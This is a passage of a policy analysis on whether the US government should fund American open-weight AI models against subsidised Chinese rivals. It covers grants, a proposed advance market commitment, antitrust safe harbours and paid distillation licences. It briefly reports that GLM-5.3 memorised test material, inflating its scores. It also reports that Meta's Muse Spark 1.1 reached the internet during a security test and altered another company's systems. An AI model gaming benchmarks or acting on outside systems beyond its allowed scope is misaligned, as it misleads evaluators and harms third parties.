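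Some companies can avoid this problem because they sell something else. Amazon earns money when customers run Ergo on its cloud, and Ergo's licence requires large rival hosts to negotiate a contract before offering it. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. OpenAI and Google publish open models alongside better closed ones that they charge for. A start-up with only an open model can sell support or customisation, but so can its competitors. Hedlin notes that some open-weight laboratories report trouble raising capital because investors view a business less favourably if it gives its weights away.

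Chinese developers have the same problem but more help. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House China committee, found that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and are supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". American start-ups therefore compete with free models whose developers may not need to break even soon.

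This is probably the best economic argument for American subsidies, but American businesses benefit from cheap Chinese models as long as Beijing helps pay for them. The case for public money depends on whether the United States would struggle to replace those models if they became expensive, unavailable or unsafe.

### What federal agencies have provided

The Action Plan noted that cloud companies often want long contracts for computing power, which most academics and many start-ups cannot afford. It proposed a financial market for computing power, like those where traders buy commodities for immediate or future delivery. Such a market could make short rentals easier to find, but renters would still have to pay for them.

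The plan also called for expanding the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for computing time, data and access to models, which federal agencies and private companies contribute. NSF counted more than 400 participating research teams by August 2025. The pilot is far smaller than the version a federal task force recommended in 2023, which would have cost $2.6 billion over six years. A draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan still referred to NAIRR as a pilot in June 2026, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). NAIRR mainly helps people study and adapt models, and its shared computing is a poor substitute for the thousands of chips a developer needs to train a leading model.

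The largest public grant specifically for open models went to the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that develops OLMo. In August 2025 NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia committed $77 million in computing systems and software. The five-year project, which includes four universities, is meant to produce fully open models for science, with their training data and code as well as their weights. The institute released Olmo 3 that November, only three months after the award, so the grant probably paid for little of that model.

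The Energy Department has put more money into AI for science in general. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for such projects, mostly at national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Argonne has since launched a service that gives the department's researchers remote access to AI models (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service*). The service helps scientists use models but does little to help companies recover the cost of training them.

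The Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August 2026 to produce open-weight models for fields such as materials science, fusion and biology. The first will be Genesis-Science-1, designed to carry out scientific computing tasks and keep a record that other researchers can reproduce. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee, an American start-up, leads the model's development, and scientists at the national laboratories supply reviewed material.

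The department also asked outside organisations to contribute models, scientific data, tests and examples of expert work. It closed the first round of data applications a week after the launch and asked successful applicants to deliver two weeks later. Applications go through five checks, covering scientific fit, legal rights, the availability of experts, technical integration and final selection. The initiative's website (Department of Energy, 2026) offers selected contributors credit in the technical report and early access for evaluation, but does not mention payment.

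The launch announcement for Genesis-Science-1 gives no release date. It also gives no budget, so it is hard to tell how much of the cost the government is bearing. The department may be contributing mostly data and expertise, which could be very valuable for a science model because national laboratories have data that companies cannot collect from the internet. But a science model will do little to replace the Chinese models that American companies use for coding or customer service.

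| Programme | Amount | Main recipients | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Mostly contributed computing, data and software | Researchers and teachers | More than 400 research teams by August 2025 |
| NSF and Nvidia grant | $152 million over five years | Allen Institute for AI and four universities | Project under way; the institute continues to publish open models |
| Energy Department science awards | $320 million, for AI in science generally | Mostly national laboratories | Research projects; few directly support open-model developers |
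| Genesis Open Models Initiative | No published budget | Arcee is the first company partner | Genesis-Science-1 announced; applications for contributions opened |

### What Congress and the House committees want to add

The main bill on this subject would encourage people to use American open models but would not pay anyone to train them. Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, and a House subcommittee approved it on 1 September. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would identify whatever keeps people from adopting American open models, work with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

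Commerce would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for censorship, inaccuracy, and risks to personal data, supply chains and national security. It would publish the results and compare the models' cost, performance and use with those of American alternatives. The comparison could help a company that wants to stop using Qwen but does not know which American model would do the same job at a similar price.

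The bill covers open models that "U.S. persons" develop and make available, and excludes models from countries such as China or from organisations those countries control. The summary doesn't make clear whether the bill covers American versions of Chinese models, such as Perplexity's R1 1776, so Commerce might promote a model that the Senate's defence bill would ban from Pentagon work.

PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists the bill as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill does not appear to have advanced beyond the subcommittee, and it has until early January to pass.

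The House committees' November report went further, and its first group of recommendations is called "Build the American Alternative". The two chairmen urged Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to direct agencies to use their products, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post. They argued that government use would give private customers more confidence.

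Computing time would help a start-up more than a report on barriers would, because computing is one of its largest costs. But scientists and nuclear weapons researchers already use the national laboratories' supercomputers, and a long training run for a private company would take time away from them. To carry out the chairmen's proposal, the government would have to add machines or decide whose work should wait.

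### Paying for a model after it meets a standard

Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to pay for a product that does not exist yet if it meets set conditions. Starting in 2009, donors used this method to pay for doses of pneumococcal vaccine for poorer countries, with $1.5 billion in commitments. Because nobody buys copies of a free model, Hedlin's version would work more like a prize. The government would set objective criteria for performance and safety, then pay laboratories whose open models met them. It would not take shares in the companies, whereas it did take shares in Intel in 2025.

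The promise matters only if it changes a developer's decision. A simple model of that decision uses four quantities:

- *C*, the cost of training
- *p*, the chance that the model meets the standard
- *R*, what a successful model would earn from other sources, such as hosting and support
- *A*, the government's payment

Ignoring delays and assuming a failed model earns nothing, the developer expects to gain from investing if *p* × (*R* + *A*) is greater than *C*. The payment *A* must therefore exceed *C* / *p* − *R*.

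Suppose, using invented numbers, that training costs $900 million, the chance of success is 60 per cent, and a successful model would earn $600 million from other sources. The government would have to pay more than $900 million, because 900 / 0.6 − 600 = 900. The table shows what happens with a payment of $1 billion and if some of the assumptions change.

| Invented situation | Expected income | Training cost | Does the developer invest? |
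|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, no commitment | 0.6 × $600m = $360m | $900m | No |
| Start-up, certain to receive $1bn if it succeeds | 0.6 × $1,600m = $960m | $900m | Yes |
| Start-up, 80% confident that the government will pay | 0.6 × $1,400m = $840m | $900m | No |
| Cloud company with $1.6bn in other income, no commitment | 0.6 × $1,600m = $960m | $900m | Yes |

In the third row, a modest doubt about whether the government will keep its promise is enough to stop the project. The doubt is realistic because federal agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not provided, and priorities could change while a model is in development. Congress would have to set the money aside at the start. The start-up could then use the commitment to raise private investment before it had finished anything.

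The cloud company in the last row would publish its model without any help. If it qualified for the payment, taxpayers would give it $1 billion for something it already planned to do. A well-designed scheme would therefore set a standard that companies were unlikely to meet for commercial reasons alone, such as full documentation of the training data or safeguards that survive further training.

Choosing the tests would also be difficult. Developers would train for any benchmark the government announced, and GLM-5.3's memorization of test material shows how misleading a high score can be. CAISI could keep some test questions secret and update the performance standard as other open models improved. If the standard stayed as it was when Congress approved the scheme, the government might pay for a model that was only ordinary by the time it arrived.

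The payment could also give officials advance notice of open releases. A developer that wanted the money would have to submit its model for testing, and the government could require this before publication. Because developers could decline to take part, this condition would be much easier to defend in court than a licensing requirement. It would not affect a company that did not need the money, such as Amazon.

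Hedlin thinks the government should commit tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would be more than 130 times the Allen Institute's grant. But Arcee says its Trinity family of open models, which includes one with 400 billion parameters, cost about $20 million in total. Matching the best closed models would cost much more, but the government could learn a lot from a smaller scheme before committing so much.

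### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's proposal would rely on legal protection instead of federal spending. It is based on the view that American open releases are voluntary and one-off. A company choosing a model to build on cannot know whether it will have a successor, whereas new versions of the main Chinese model families have appeared regularly. But the leading American laboratories want Congress to let them cooperate against security threats without breaking antitrust law.

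Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do. Felstead (2025) explains that joint testing and shared safety information could make a race between laboratories less dangerous, but that the risk of an investigation may deter laboratories from cooperating. If several companies agreed to delay a dangerous type of model, for example, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict output. A safe harbour would protect specified kinds of cooperation from such claims.

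Under the Manhattan Institute's proposed trade, laboratories that used the safe harbour could cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation. Other companies would get American models that they could host, modify and include in their plans.

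The schedule would largely determine how much the public gained. Open models are only a few months behind closed ones, so if a laboratory waited a year after a model's first release to publish its weights, the model would probably trail the best open alternatives, although some customers would still prefer it because it was American. If the laboratory waited only two months, the weights could give attackers abilities that no other open model offered. The independent evaluators would therefore have to judge each model's marginal risk at the time of publication.

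A laboratory that did not want to give away a valuable model might also prefer that it fail the evaluation. If the laboratory kept its antitrust protection after a failure, it would have little reason to make the model safe enough to publish. Congress could require the laboratory to offer a safer version within a set time or lose the protection.

Whether this would work depends largely on how much the laboratories want the safe harbour. Existing law reduces the penalties for companies that register a joint research venture, and the leading laboratories might prefer some legal uncertainty to giving away their models. A broader safe harbour would attract them more, but it would be more dangerous for customers if the companies used it to coordinate prices or keep out competitors. The best version would cover only narrow activities, such as reporting fraudulent accounts and testing each other's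 models, but it might then offer too little to persuade a company like Anthropic to publish its weights.

The trade would cost taxpayers little and would make companies, not officials, responsible for producing the models. It would also link openness to a risk evaluation, which the August testing framework reportedly does not. But it would help open start-ups only indirectly, by giving them better models to build on, and it could hurt start-ups that sell their own models.

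### Paid rights to distil closed models

Hedlin also suggests that closed laboratories such as OpenAI or Anthropic sell American open-weight start-ups the right to train on their models' answers. The laboratories would not have to publish any weights. The buyer would save some of the work of creating training examples, and the seller would earn money from a competitor.

Such training usually breaks the closed developers' terms of use, and technical barriers are making it harder. Zhou reported that in October 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature called "preserved thinking", which stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. These measures target large-scale copying, but they could also make unauthorised distillation harder for American developers. A paid licence could give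 approved buyers better access than large-scale copiers or American developers have now.

Once the buyer published the new model's weights, anyone, including Chinese developers, could download the model, modify it and train on its answers. The closed laboratory would therefore lose some of its lead over all its competitors, and would want a higher price to make up for that. It might sell access only to older models, or exclude answers about hacking and biology. Excluding those answers would be good for safety and would matter little to most commercial users.

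Companies can already make these deals, so the government's role could be small. Antitrust law would be a problem only if the closed laboratories agreed on prices or terms with each other. An advance market commitment could also help, because a start-up might pay for a distillation licence with the money it expected to receive. But the arrangement would leave open developers dependent on companies that have good reasons to limit their competitors' strength, so it is better as a supplement to independent research than as a replacement for it.

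### Whether American open models need the money

The most serious objection to public support is that it would subsidise risk, as NTIA warned in 2024. If the government pays developers to match the best closed models, it may pay for weights that make attacks easier.

Supporters reply that open models also help defenders. In an August 2026 letter on open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), companies accept that the risks are "real and distinct" but argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also point out that closed models can fail or suffer breaches. Hedlin argues that if both the United States and China had leading open models, the two governments could accept matching safety rules, whereas a proposal from a country with no such models might look like an attempt to hold back its rival.

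These replies justify funding open models that are roughly level with the best ones already public, but not models that are much better at hacking, since defenders can get early access to a closed model instead. Public funders should test models before release and refuse to pay for publication when the marginal risk is high. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* explains why a plan to publish a model is a poor reason to test it less. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2.

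Another objection is that officials would choose which companies to support, perhaps for political reasons. This risk is greatest with direct partnerships. The Genesis initiative began with a single company, Arcee, although the Energy Department is inviting others to join. A commitment to pay any developer that meets published criteria would leave less to officials' judgement, but the criteria could still favour certain companies. For example, a requirement to match the largest Chinese models would exclude a laboratory that made excellent small models, even though small models account for most downloads.

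The most direct argument against large subsidies is that private companies are already publishing American open models. Recent releases include Ergo, Nemotron, Inkling and Muse Glimmer, a smaller Meta model. Reflection AI, the start-up behind Beam, raised $2 billion in October 2025 in a funding round that Nvidia led. This suggests that investors will sometimes back an open developer without a large cloud business. Hedlin also cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity, so the country as a whole has plenty available for training.

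But most of these examples depend on a few companies' wider plans, such as Amazon's for its cloud business and Nvidia's for its chips. Meta built its reputation in open AI on Llama, then kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed. A company that builds a product on one of these model families has no guarantee that the next version will be open. Releases by private companies have also narrowed the gap with China but not closed it.

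Spending tens of billions of dollars on general-purpose open models would be premature on this evidence. Ergo appeared only days ago, and nobody yet knows whether American companies will switch to it from Qwen and Kimi. Public money has a clearer purpose where companies gain little from being open. Examples include models with fully published training data, scientific models built on national laboratories' records, and methods for removing dangerous abilities so that users cannot easily restore them. A modest advance market commitment could reward these removal methods, since customers rarely pay extra for them.

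Support of this kind would affect the four test cases slowly. An American developer about to publish (case 1) might accept tests in return for money or computing time, but the support would not affect Ergo's existing copies (case 2). Hosts of Chinese models and companies that build on them (cases 3 and 4) would get more alternatives, but would adopt them only if the alternatives were good and cheap enough. For companies that can switch as easily as DoorDash, the lack of a competitive replacement may be a bigger obstacle than the work of switching.
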